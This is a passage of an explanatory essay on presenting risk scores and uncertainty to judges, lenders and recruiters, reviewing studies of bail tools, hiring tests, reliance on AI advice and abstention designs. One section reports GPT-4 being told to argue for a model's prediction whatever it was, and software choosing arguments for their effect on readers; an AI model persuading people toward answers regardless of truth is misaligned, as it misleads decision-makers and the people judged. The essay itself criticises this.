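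There is little evidence that plots help. The bar charts above did not help former jurors or court staff much, and none of the court experiments tested a dot plot, which would draw 100 dots and colour in 45 of them. A dot plot may help some people, but many can't read graphs well. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), a study of how the public reads forecasts with several kinds of uncertainty, the median participant scored 2 out of 4 on graph literacy. A plot should therefore have a sentence beside it giving the same numbers.

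Hiring tools usually rank people. *Humble AI in the real-world* (Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues, 2025) describes a display of uncertain ranks that the team built for a widely used recruitment platform. Their software repeatedly hides random parts of each candidate's profile and rescores the candidate. It then simulates thousands of possible rankings (the developer can change the number) and reports how often each candidate lands in each place. A candidate might plausibly rank anywhere from 20th to 300th.

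With 1,000 candidates per job, most were indistinguishable because their possible ranks overlapped. For half of the 16 jobs in the study, the 50 candidates with the best average rank included at most 12 of the original top 50. Hiding random details measures how much a score depends on particular details in a profile, not how uncertain the candidate's job performance is. It might also be a harsher test than real résumés face.

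Nair's team showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers but ran no controlled test. One participant raised a problem that applies to every format in this section. The display listed candidates with uncertain predictions separately, and a recruiter could easily blame those candidates for the software's uncertainty. Someone with an unusual career would then lose out because the tool had marked its prediction about her as uncertain. The wording should attribute the uncertainty to the tool, for example with "the tool has little data on careers like this one" instead of "uncertain candidate".

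### Adjusting the number for the reader

People may misjudge even a correct percentage. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh risks, describes this with a curve that turns a stated probability p into the weight people give it:

w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is .71, a value fitted to Americans, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for this by reporting more extreme numbers. For example, if people treat 90% as 80%, the tool shows 90% when the true chance is 80%.

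They tested the idea on 175 people recruited online, who played loan officers. Each person read about a borrower, said how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the tool's probability of repayment, and could then change their answer. Calibrating the model did not by itself align decisions with its predictions, but adding the adjustment did, and that version produced a significantly higher correlation between the two than any other. Participants said they trusted all the versions about equally.

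Calibration could make little difference here because the original model's probabilities were off by only about 6 percentage points on average. Correcting errors of 20 or 30 points, such as those in some language models, might have a visible effect on lenders.

Adjusting the stated probability to offset misreading is a bad idea for screening tools. A lender who checks the records will find that borrowers with a stated 90% chance repaid only 80% of the time, and will rightly stop believing the tool. The experiment also rewarded decisions that followed the predictions, which isn't the same as rewarding good loans. A tool can reduce misreading honestly by stating the actual 80% and adding "20 of 100 did not repay".

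### A model report

A good report to a judge would put these pieces together in a few sentences. For the 21-year-old, using the invented court records from earlier and supposing that the county's overall rate is 37%, it could read:

> Of every 100 people this county released with the same scores as this defendant, about 45 were arrested again for any offence before their case closed, and 55 were not. Among everyone the county released, 37 of 100 were arrested again. The figure of 45 comes from 400 past cases, and chance differences between samples could put it anywhere from 40 to 50. Other models of nearly equal accuracy gave this defendant a 36 to 52% chance of a new arrest. The records leave out people who stayed in jail, so the rate for everyone with these scores may differ. They count arrests, which can miss crimes and include mistakes. The tool has no information about his job, his housing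 or how he would get to court.

The job applicant who scored at the 95th percentile in a structured interview needs a different report, because her employer has no records of its own and must rely on published research:

> Of 100 applicants with an interview score this high, about 78 should perform better in the job than the average applicant and 22 should perform worse. Without the interview, the split would be 50 and 50. These figures are calculated from an average of published studies, not from data on this employer's staff. Interviews work better in some workplaces than in others, so the 78 could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 93. Most of the studies tested people who already had the job, so the figures don't refer to a set period after hiring. Nobody has checked how well this interview predicts performance here.

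The range of 62 to 93 comes from repeating the earlier calculation with validity coefficients from roughly .18 to .66. Based on Sackett and colleagues' figures, the middle 80% of workplaces fall between those two values. Because the range of 62 to 93 is so wide, an employer who hires in large numbers should start keeping records.

Only some parts of these reports have experiments behind them.

| Part of the report | What supports it |
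|---|---|
| A number instead of a label alone | Tested: lowered former jurors' estimates, though many still guessed too high |
| "45 of 100" instead of "45%" | Tested, with conflicting results. Chosen because it names the group |
| The chance of the opposite outcome | Tested only as a replacement for the chance of failure, with conflicting results. Giving both is reasoned |
| The outcome and period | Partly tested: former jurors overestimated risk for periods the expert hadn't covered |
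| The base rate | Reasoned: former jurors did well with one, but no group heard a number without it |
| A range around the number | Tested on court professionals: no effect on release decisions. Included to show where more information would help |
| Who was in the data and what is missing | Reasoned |

*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* argues that a court needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how many people with the defendant's risk factors will reoffend, because without one it is hard to decide whether the risk justifies detention. If a tool calls the risk "high" without defining the word, it leaves that decision partly to whoever chose the word. A judge also needs to know which facts the tool lacks, because she can't correct for them otherwise.

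The first hearing after an arrest often lasts between one and five minutes, according to Policy Research, so a judge may read only the opening lines of a long statement. The statement should therefore begin with the outcome and the two frequencies. The limits can follow for the lawyers, who have more reason to look for them.

### Pollanen's warning

Pollanen proposes putting a short warning on the report of any defendant who gets a violence flag. The warning begins by stating that the flag "does NOT mean the defendant will be violent". It then gives the flag's accuracy at a likelihood ratio of about 4 and a base rate of about 3%, which is about one correct flag in nine, or 11%. It adds that this is well below "more likely than not" and that a court would detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. He would also bar courts from using the label to support high-confidence detention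 decisions when fewer than 20% of flags are right.

The warning is brief and puts a number next to an alarming label, the change with the best experimental support. But it leaves out people without the flag, so a judge can't tell whether 11% is unusually high or normal for her court. It also doesn't define a violent offence or state the period the 11% covers. The figures are generic, so a county where violence is more common or the flag works less well would need its own.

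The comparison with "more likely than not" is harder to defend, because 50% isn't the right cut-off for every decision. The figure of nine detentions per offence is also irrelevant to a judge who is considering only weekly phone calls.

With Bernalillo County's figures, the warning could instead read: "Of 100 people released with this flag, about 9 faced a new violent charge before their case closed and 91 did not. Of 100 people released without it, about 4 did." This is no longer than Pollanen's version, and it gives the judge the comparison she needs between people with and without the flag. No experiment has tested either wording, but a court could run one cheaply by showing each judge one version at random and asking how likely they thought violence was.

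## What decision-makers do with the score

Even a well-worded score is useful only if it improves decisions, and in court it often hasn't. Judges regularly overrule the tools' recommendations, and in the most careful trial so far, showing the score to a judge didn't make decisions more accurate. But volunteers choosing job candidates in an online experiment copied a biased AI almost completely. Much of the difference is probably due to what people already know and believe about a case.

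### A trial with one judge

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing any money. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial covering 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the defendant's PSA scores and a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

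The judge went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, usually because it was harsher than the judge thought necessary. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. That increase is a better measure of the tool's influence than the overall agreement rate, because the judge would have made the recommended decision for most defendants anyway.

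The judge could err by requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, or by giving a signature bond to someone who went on to commit a new offence. Showing the judge the score had no detectable effect on how often either error happened, or on the total number of errors.

Randomizing who sees the score makes it possible to count needless bail decisions, even though nobody knows what those defendants would have done on a signature bond (the selective labels problem). An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows how.

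| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 600 | 570 |
| Signature bond, new offence | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 300 |

Because the groups were formed at random, each contains about the same number of people who would commit no new offence on a signature bond. The judge released 600 of these people on a signature bond without the score and 570 with it, and so needlessly required bail from 30 more people with the score. However, the judge made 20 fewer releases that led to a new offence. Overall, the judge made 10 more mistakes with the score.

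The trial can't measure the tool's own decisions as directly, because no judge let it decide a case. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results it could have had in the cases where it disagreed with the judge. Even in the best case, the tool would have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge was clearly better overall if a needless bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a missed new offence. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

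Llama 3, an open language model much less capable than those of 2026, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts the PSA uses.

Some of the tool's harshness may come from the county's formula for turning PSA scores into recommendations, not from the scores themselves.

These are interim results, from about 40% of the cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, also point out that only one judge took part and saw the score only for even-numbered cases. Judges like to be consistent, so one who has no score for half of her cases may ignore it in the rest. She may also learn patterns from the scores she sees and apply them to defendants whose scores she can't see. Either could make the score seem to influence her decisions less than it would if she always saw it. A trial with many judges, some of whom saw the score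 far more often than others, could test this.

### Virginia's sentences

Virginia's courts began using a risk score in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies, because the state wanted to keep more low-risk offenders out of prison and jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cut-off, for whom the tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail, with people just above it. The two groups should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

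The judges paid attention to the score, but fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended for an alternative got one. The overall rate of incarceration didn't change, because harsher sentences for high scorers cancelled out the leniency towards low scorers. There was also no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so the tool gives young people high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. A judge who gives a 19-year-old with a high score a lighter sentence may understand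 the prediction but think he is less to blame, and in that case a more accurate score wouldn't change her mind.

In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

The tool also provided little information about who would reoffend. Even a model that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. In the courts that responded most to the score, the gap between Black and white defendants' sentences widened, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges used their discretion to sentence them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

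### Advice that shifts the blame

Kentucky changed the advice that came with a risk score without changing the score. Judges there set bail by phone, usually within a day of the defendant's arrival at the jail. A court officer describes the case, and the judge decides in a few minutes. Officers could already tell judges whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but before the law judges had set bail without money in only 32%.

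Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions. For people at low or moderate risk, decisions without money bail rose by about 50% compared with those for people at high risk, for whom the law recommended nothing. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 80% of cases, and this may explain part of the rise. Allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40% increase among people near the cut-off to the recommendation itself.

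A further check covered only people with minor charges and no risk factors. Their risk was obviously low, so the tool gave judges no new information about them. The share who got bail without money still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that nobody can see the opposite mistake, holding someone who would have behaved well. After the law changed, a judge could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature.

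The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have become more lenient because they learned from the new law what the legislature wanted, whether or not they worried about blame. Either way, a tool that also recommends an action can have very different effects from one that only reports a number, even when the prediction is identical.

Many judges still overruled the recommendation, which they could do by saying only a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that full compliance in Kentucky would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. It rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. These rates include people who paid money bail, so they can't be compared directly with Albright's figures.

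### Judges who follow the tool more often

Judges differ widely in how often they follow a risk assessment tool's recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, looked at cases in which a tool recommended release. About 15% of judges followed the recommendation less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from it, they often gave more weight than the tool did to the defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge. The researchers could not explain about half of the variation between judges from what they knew about the judges.

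The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet the two groups' defendants reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the tool more often. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if other judges followed it more, courts could release more people without harming public safety.

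This is good evidence that the stricter judges were detaining many people needlessly, but weaker evidence that the lenient judges were using the tool. A judge who released everyone would match every release recommendation even if they ignored the tool.

The finding is consistent with the Dane County trial. RAND studied recommendations to release people, which many judges found too lenient, while the tool in Dane County was usually harsher than the judge. If judges followed a tool more often, they would reduce needless detention only if the tool was more lenient than they were.

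### Managers who overrule a hiring test

There is better evidence from hiring that people lose something by overruling a tool. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The data covered more than 300,000 hires in jobs such as data entry and call-centre work, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2015). Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and fit with the job, and an algorithm turned the answers into a colour-coded recommendation, with green for the most promising.

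The companies introduced the test at 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that didn't yet. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that employees hired using the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still overrule the test, but among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more often made worse hires on average.

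A manager might overrule the test because she has noticed something it missed, such as an applicant's obvious enthusiasm. If managers mostly had good reasons like this, those who overruled the test often should have hired people who stayed at least as long as other managers' hires. Their hires left sooner, so many of their exceptions probably came from mistakes or bias.

But nobody assigned managers at random to overrule the test. An unpleasant manager might both ignore the test and drive new employees away. The study also measured success by how long people stayed, so a manager who hired excellent salespeople would look like a poor judge of applicants if they soon left for better jobs.

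A score adds more when it contains information that the decision-maker lacks. This may explain why overruling the tool hurt in these companies, while following it didn't help in Dane County. The hiring test gave managers answers to questions that they probably hadn't asked. The PSA mostly summarises a defendant's age, charge and record, much of which a judge may already know.

### Following a biased AI

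The University of Washington experiment in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) shows how far people can go in the other direction. The analysis covered 1,526 of the hiring decisions made by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two white and two from another group (Black, Hispanic or Asian). The fifth lacked the qualifications. Anyone who left him out had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

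The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its bias. The "moderate" bias imitated the preferences of three real language models, or reversed them. The "severe" bias recommended candidates from only one group. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner, the results were:

| Recommendation | Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose more white candidates |
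|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants resisted the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and then only slightly. Even people who said the recommendations were poor often changed their choices to match them.

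Because the four main candidates were equally qualified, following the AI never meant choosing a worse candidate. Its recommendations only broke ties, and a participant who saw only a few decisions could easily have missed the pattern. Over thousands of decisions, though, the same recommendations would shut out a whole group. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted obviously bad advice.

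A hurried human review may offer little protection. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. That 80% could include organisations whose reviewers spend a minute on each résumé and approve every biased recommendation.

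As a possible remedy, the researchers also had some participants first take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status. This seemed to make them about 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. None of the individual comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on it yet.

### Why judges overrule and volunteers follow

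People follow advice less when they already have a firm opinion. In a puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered first and then saw an AI's answer. Those who were least sure of their own answer adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those who were most sure did so 36% of the time. A score is therefore likely to influence a volunteer choosing among four equally good résumés more than a judge with a case file and years of experience, who probably starts out fairly sure.

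Experience alone probably doesn't explain why judges and volunteers respond differently to scores, because participants in the résumé experiment who had hired people before were influenced about as much as the others. Time pressure isn't a sufficient explanation either, since Kentucky's judges decided within minutes and still often overruled the recommendation. Judges also have aims that the tool ignores, such as being lenient with young people, and may face public anger if a release goes wrong. No study has given judges and volunteers the same task, so how much each difference matters is unknown.

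The same person may rely on the score at one stage and ignore it at another. A recruiter with 800 applications may accept the software's top 20 without much thought, because she knows almost nothing about the rest. After interviewing three finalists, she may ignore their scores. The score then has the most influence at the stage where she is least able to notice its mistakes. Developers should test the tool most carefully for that stage, even if users seem more interested in how it rates the finalists.

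### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People can err by following a tool's advice when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting it when it is right (under-reliance). In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion.

When the AI was wrong, people who started with the right answer gave it up 46% of the time (94 of 203 cases). When the AI was right, people who started with a wrong answer still ended with a wrong one 58% of the time (281 of 481). Overall, people's accuracy rose only from 65% to 68%, although the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

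A warning can reduce over-reliance just by making people distrust every prediction, so measuring only over-reliance can make a harmful warning look successful. Suppose a tool gives a yes-or-no prediction for 100 people and is right about 60 of them. Someone who always follows it gets 60 right. If a warning makes her reject a quarter of the predictions at random, she will, on average, reject 10 wrong ones and 15 right ones. Her over-reliance falls from 40 cases to 30, but her under-reliance rises from none to 15, and she now gets only 55 right.

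*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI hedged its answers. Users accepted fewer of them and felt less confident, but they were no more accurate. A display of uncertainty helps only if it makes people reject wrong advice more often than right advice.

### Does showing uncertainty help?

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes an experiment that showed people the AI's confidence in each recommendation. They sensibly accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions didn't improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were hard for the AI.

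Knowing that a prediction is uncertain mainly helps people who can find out more, as the lender could by checking Ben's bank statements. Without other information, the tool's prediction is often still the best one available.

Chen and colleagues gave people an AI's suggestion, then added one of six displays. Showing both the AI's confidence and the participant's own significantly improved accuracy but not trust in the AI. Questions that prompted people to reflect on the suggestion produced no significant improvement, but they tested each display on only 18 people and could easily have missed a real benefit. By contrast, *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

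The experiment closest to screening is in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. A statistical model gave them a recommendation, which was right 76% of the time for income and 62% for reoffending. GPT-4 then wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to the recommendation.

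These analyses didn't significantly improve accuracy, whether people saw them all at once or one at a time. That isn't surprising, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to explain how the facts supported the model's prediction, whatever it was. For reoffending, this meant GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer in nearly four cases out of ten. The researchers also told GPT-4 that the study aimed to increase human trust in AI advice.

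Li and colleagues then built software that chose which analyses to show. It learned from earlier participants how each kind of analysis changed people's decisions, and picked the analyses most likely to lead to a correct decision. People saw fewer analyses, made more accurate decisions and over-relied on the model less.

This is the most promising of these results, but courts should be wary of it. The software selects arguments for their effect on the reader, and a defence lawyer could reasonably object to a program that controls which considerations a judge sees. It also has to estimate when the recommendation is likely to be wrong. A simpler tool could build that estimate into the probability and show everyone the same figure.

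Other displays changed how people felt about an AI, or how often they agreed with it, without improving their decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways to show uncertainty in a language model's answers:

| How the display showed uncertainty | What changed |
|---|---|
| Token by token | People agreed with the AI more often but were no better at spotting its errors |
| For relations within the answer | People said they relied on the AI more, and checked outside sources less, but didn't agree with it more often |
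| For the answer as a whole | People were less confident in their own final answers |

A recruiter who sees a neat diagram of what the screening software is unsure about may think someone has already checked these things, and not call the applicant's former employer.

Explaining the uncertainty can also have no effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People in every group were more confident when the AI was more certain, so they noticed the certainty even without an explanation.

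Researchers therefore need to measure decisions as well as trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. Explanations and other interventions made people better at this in seven studies, made them worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

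Most of these experiments used people with no special training. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. A volunteer has much less at stake in misjudging a fictional borrower than a judge has in releasing the wrong person. Volunteers also usually see all the information about the case on one screen, while a judge hears from lawyers and can ask questions.

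The task in a study often differs from the one a decision-maker faces. Li and colleagues asked people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, a question that has a right answer. A court must decide what to do about the risk, and two judges who agree on a 45% chance of arrest can reasonably choose different release terms.

Counts of over-reliance are hard to interpret when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 60% chance of reoffending, and a tool predicts that all of them will. A participant who always agrees with the tool makes the best possible predictions. But about 40 of the defendants won't reoffend, and the experiment will count each of those cases as over-reliance, even though she couldn't have identified them from the files. To see whether a display helps, researchers should compare her accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve from the same facts,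 not with 100%.

A county could use the Dane County method to test these displays on real decisions, randomly giving some judges only the score and others the score with a range and a list of missing facts. It could then compare needless bail decisions and new offences between the two groups. It should also record how often the judges asked for more information.

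## When a tool should withhold or mark a prediction

A tool can withhold its least certain predictions and leave the judge or lender to decide without them, which researchers call abstention, or it can show them with a warning. A warning is usually better, because withholding a prediction discards information. But nobody has shown that such warnings improve real decisions, and the usual measure of uncertainty often flags the wrong people.

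### Two designs

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare the two designs for loans and for predictions of reoffending. In both, the tool calculates a probability p that the person will have the outcome, then converts it into a measure of uncertainty called entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when p is 0 or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50%. The organisation using the tool chooses a threshold, τ. If a prediction's entropy is below τ, the decision-maker sees the prediction as usual. If it is τ or above, one design, abstention, hides the prediction from her. The other, which Sargeant and colleagues call selective friction, shows her the prediction with a yellow warning that it is uncertain. They assume she has been trained in what the warning means.

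With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the tool would hide or mark every probability between about 32% and 68%. That includes the 21-year-old's 45% chance of arrest, which has an entropy of 0.99 bits.

### What entropy gets wrong

For a defendant who has the violence flag and an 11% chance of violence, the prediction's entropy is 0.50 bits, compared with 1 bit for a borrower who has a 50% chance of default. If the threshold is between those values, the tool withholds or marks the borrower's prediction but shows the defendant's "high risk" label without a warning, even though that label is wrong for about eight in nine of the people who get it.

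The entropy formula works correctly here. A risk of 11% is a fairly confident prediction that the defendant *won't* be violent, and a tool that always predicted the likelier outcome would predict no violence. The trouble comes from combining entropy with a label whose cut-off is far below 50%. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (2018) points out that, with two possible outcomes, choosing cases by entropy is the same as choosing them by their distance from 50%, and that it ignores how common the outcome is. But if a judge considers a missed offence eight times as bad as a needless detention, her cut-off is 11%, so this defendant is right at the cut-off, where the decision is hardest.

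Withholding predictions above an entropy threshold can also reveal that a defendant's score is high. In Pennington County, 25% of defendants with an arrest score of 2 were arrested again, as were 31% of those with a 3 and 50% of those with a 6. A tool with a threshold of 0.9 bits would show judges the two lower scores and withhold the 6. A judge who noticed this would read a missing score as a high one.

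### Other triggers

Entropy doesn't separate doubt about the outcome from doubt about its probability. In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) propose a trigger that responds only to the second kind. Their tool abstains when its expected regret, the extra loss expected from using this model instead of the best possible one, exceeds the penalty for abstaining.

Ana and Ben, the two loan applicants, each have an estimated 10% risk of default, so their predictions have the same entropy. The lender is sure of Ana's risk, so the expected regret of lending to her is zero. Ben's risk has an even chance of being 18%, in which case the loan loses $620 on average. The expected regret of lending to him is therefore $310, which is also the value of seeing his bank statements. The trigger marks Ben's prediction whenever checking his file costs less than $310, and it never marks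 Ana's.

A tool could also withhold or mark a prediction when models disagree about the person. Cooper and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, withhold a prediction if its self-consistency, the chance that two retrained models agree about the person, is below 75%. This means about 85% of the models must support a prediction for it to pass. In a test on income data, the error rate was close to 40% among the people whose predictions the method withheld and 8% among the rest, so the method did identify people who were harder to predict. But on the COMPAS data from Florida, with one common type of model, it would have left almost half of the defendants without a prediction.

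Rules that withhold or mark a prediction when there is little data tend to single out small groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by withholding a prediction only when there is enough evidence to reject both possible answers.

None of these triggers depends on which mistake is worse. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses prediction sets, which are lists of answers that should contain the true one. The tool refers a person to a human reviewer unless the list has exactly one answer. The standard way of building the lists guarantees that they contain the true answer for, say, 90% of people overall, but they can still miss it for almost everyone with a rare outcome. In the worst of 15 datasets, which included credit and fraud data, the lists contained the true answer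 for fewer than 1% of people with the rare outcome. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome raised that share by an average of 62 percentage points. Referral then saves money if a review costs less than it saves on average by preventing mistakes, assuming the reviewer is never wrong.

This method wouldn't make the violence flag reliable. Suppose a tool has an AUC of .70, its scores follow bell curves, and its lists must include the correct outcome for 90% of the people who will be violent and 90% of those who won't. It would refer about 60% of defendants to the judge. At a base rate of 3%, only about 8% of the people whose list contained just "violent" would turn out to be violent.

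### Who loses when a tool abstains

Withholding the least certain predictions normally makes the remaining ones more accurate on average, but some groups may gain nothing. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). On one dataset, predicting for only half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the group with the second lowest. On another, in which the model judged hair colour from photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model withheld more predictions.

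Withholding uncertain predictions can make a tool less accurate for a group if many of its confident predictions about that group are wrong. Suppose a model makes confident predictions about 60 people in a group of 100 and uncertain ones about the other 40, and 20 predictions of each kind are correct. Withholding the uncertain predictions lowers its accuracy for the group from 40% to 33%. Jones and colleagues found that withholding uncertain predictions helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate for all of them.

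Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found a similar problem in data closer to screening. When a model of Americans' incomes withheld the least certain fifth of its predictions, its accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. But the model mistook high earners for low earners more often among Black women than among white men, and abstention widened that gap to 40 percentage points because it reduced the error only for white men. In Wisconsin data on reoffending, abstention also widened the gaps between racial groups.

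Their alternative also withholds predictions that look discriminatory, such as a low predicted income for a Black woman when most of the ten white men most similar to her have high incomes. This halved the gap to 20 points, with 80% accuracy. The method requires the tool to use race and sex, which brings back the dispute over group averages.

Cooper and colleagues, however, rarely found that their method withheld predictions from one group much more than another, and on COMPAS the models were about equally consistent across racial groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) describes a model that predicted pupils' answers to maths questions and withheld about 20% of its predictions. The rate was 19 to 22% for every gender, but it rose with age, probably because older pupils get harder questions. Even when a tool withholds predictions equally often for each group, the remaining predictions may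 be more accurate for some groups than others, so developers need to check both the withholding rate and the accuracy for each group.

### The case for a warning

Sargeant and colleagues object to withholding uncertain predictions because it puts some people through a different process. Suppose two borrowers are equally creditworthy, but one belongs to a group with few past loans on record. The tool withholds her prediction, so she waits longer for a decision that depends on which loan officer she gets. The officer also loses a prediction that might have helped despite its uncertainty. Showing the prediction with a warning keeps her in the same process as everyone else, and Sargeant and colleagues think this would be easier to defend under Britain's Equality Act, though they don't claim that it leads to better decisions.

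Sargeant and colleagues' greatest worry about warnings is that a lender will turn down a borrower whom the tool rated as low risk, with a warning. The lender may have information that the tool lacks, or may be using the warning as an excuse to act on a prejudice. They cite Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), in which most people who overrode an algorithm did no better than chance or favoured people who were already advantaged. Sargeant and colleagues describe the people in that study as lenders, but they were bail judges.

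That finding counts equally against abstention, which relies even more on the human's judgement. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the general point that handing over a case helps only if the human handles it better than the model. A case that is hard for the tool to predict may be just as hard for a judge. The judge in the Dane County trial did about as well without the score, so hiding some scores there would probably have done little harm. Managers who overruled the hiring test made worse hires, which suggests that hiding its results would have made hiring worse.

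The best experiment on withholding comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing problems, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI gave a separate prediction for each cause. Some clinicians saw all of its predictions. For the others, the software hid the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". For the causes that the AI got wrong, the results were:

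| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions stopped the clinicians from overtreating, but they still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some read a withheld prediction as "no disease", although all the clinicians had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean that. Clinicians who had used such tools before seemed to avoid this mistake, so practice may help.

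The software in this experiment had the right answers, so it could select which predictions to hide far better than a real tool could. No clinician saw a wrong prediction with a warning attached, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have worked better than hiding the prediction.

The PSA also reports several predictions at once. If a court's software showed the two scores but withheld the violence flag, a judge could easily read the blank as "not flagged". The report would need a note explaining that the tool gives no prediction about violence for this defendant, and why.

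Decision-makers may ignore warnings too. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required five written warnings with every COMPAS report used at sentencing. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these make judges more sceptical, because judges have little way to evaluate the tool and the score still influences them once they have seen it. Judges also can't use a warning that appears on every report to identify which reports deserve more doubt. Selective warnings make this possible, but only if they are rare enough for people to keep noticing them. Sargeant and colleagues propose that the software record each warning and require the decision-maker to give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the tool.

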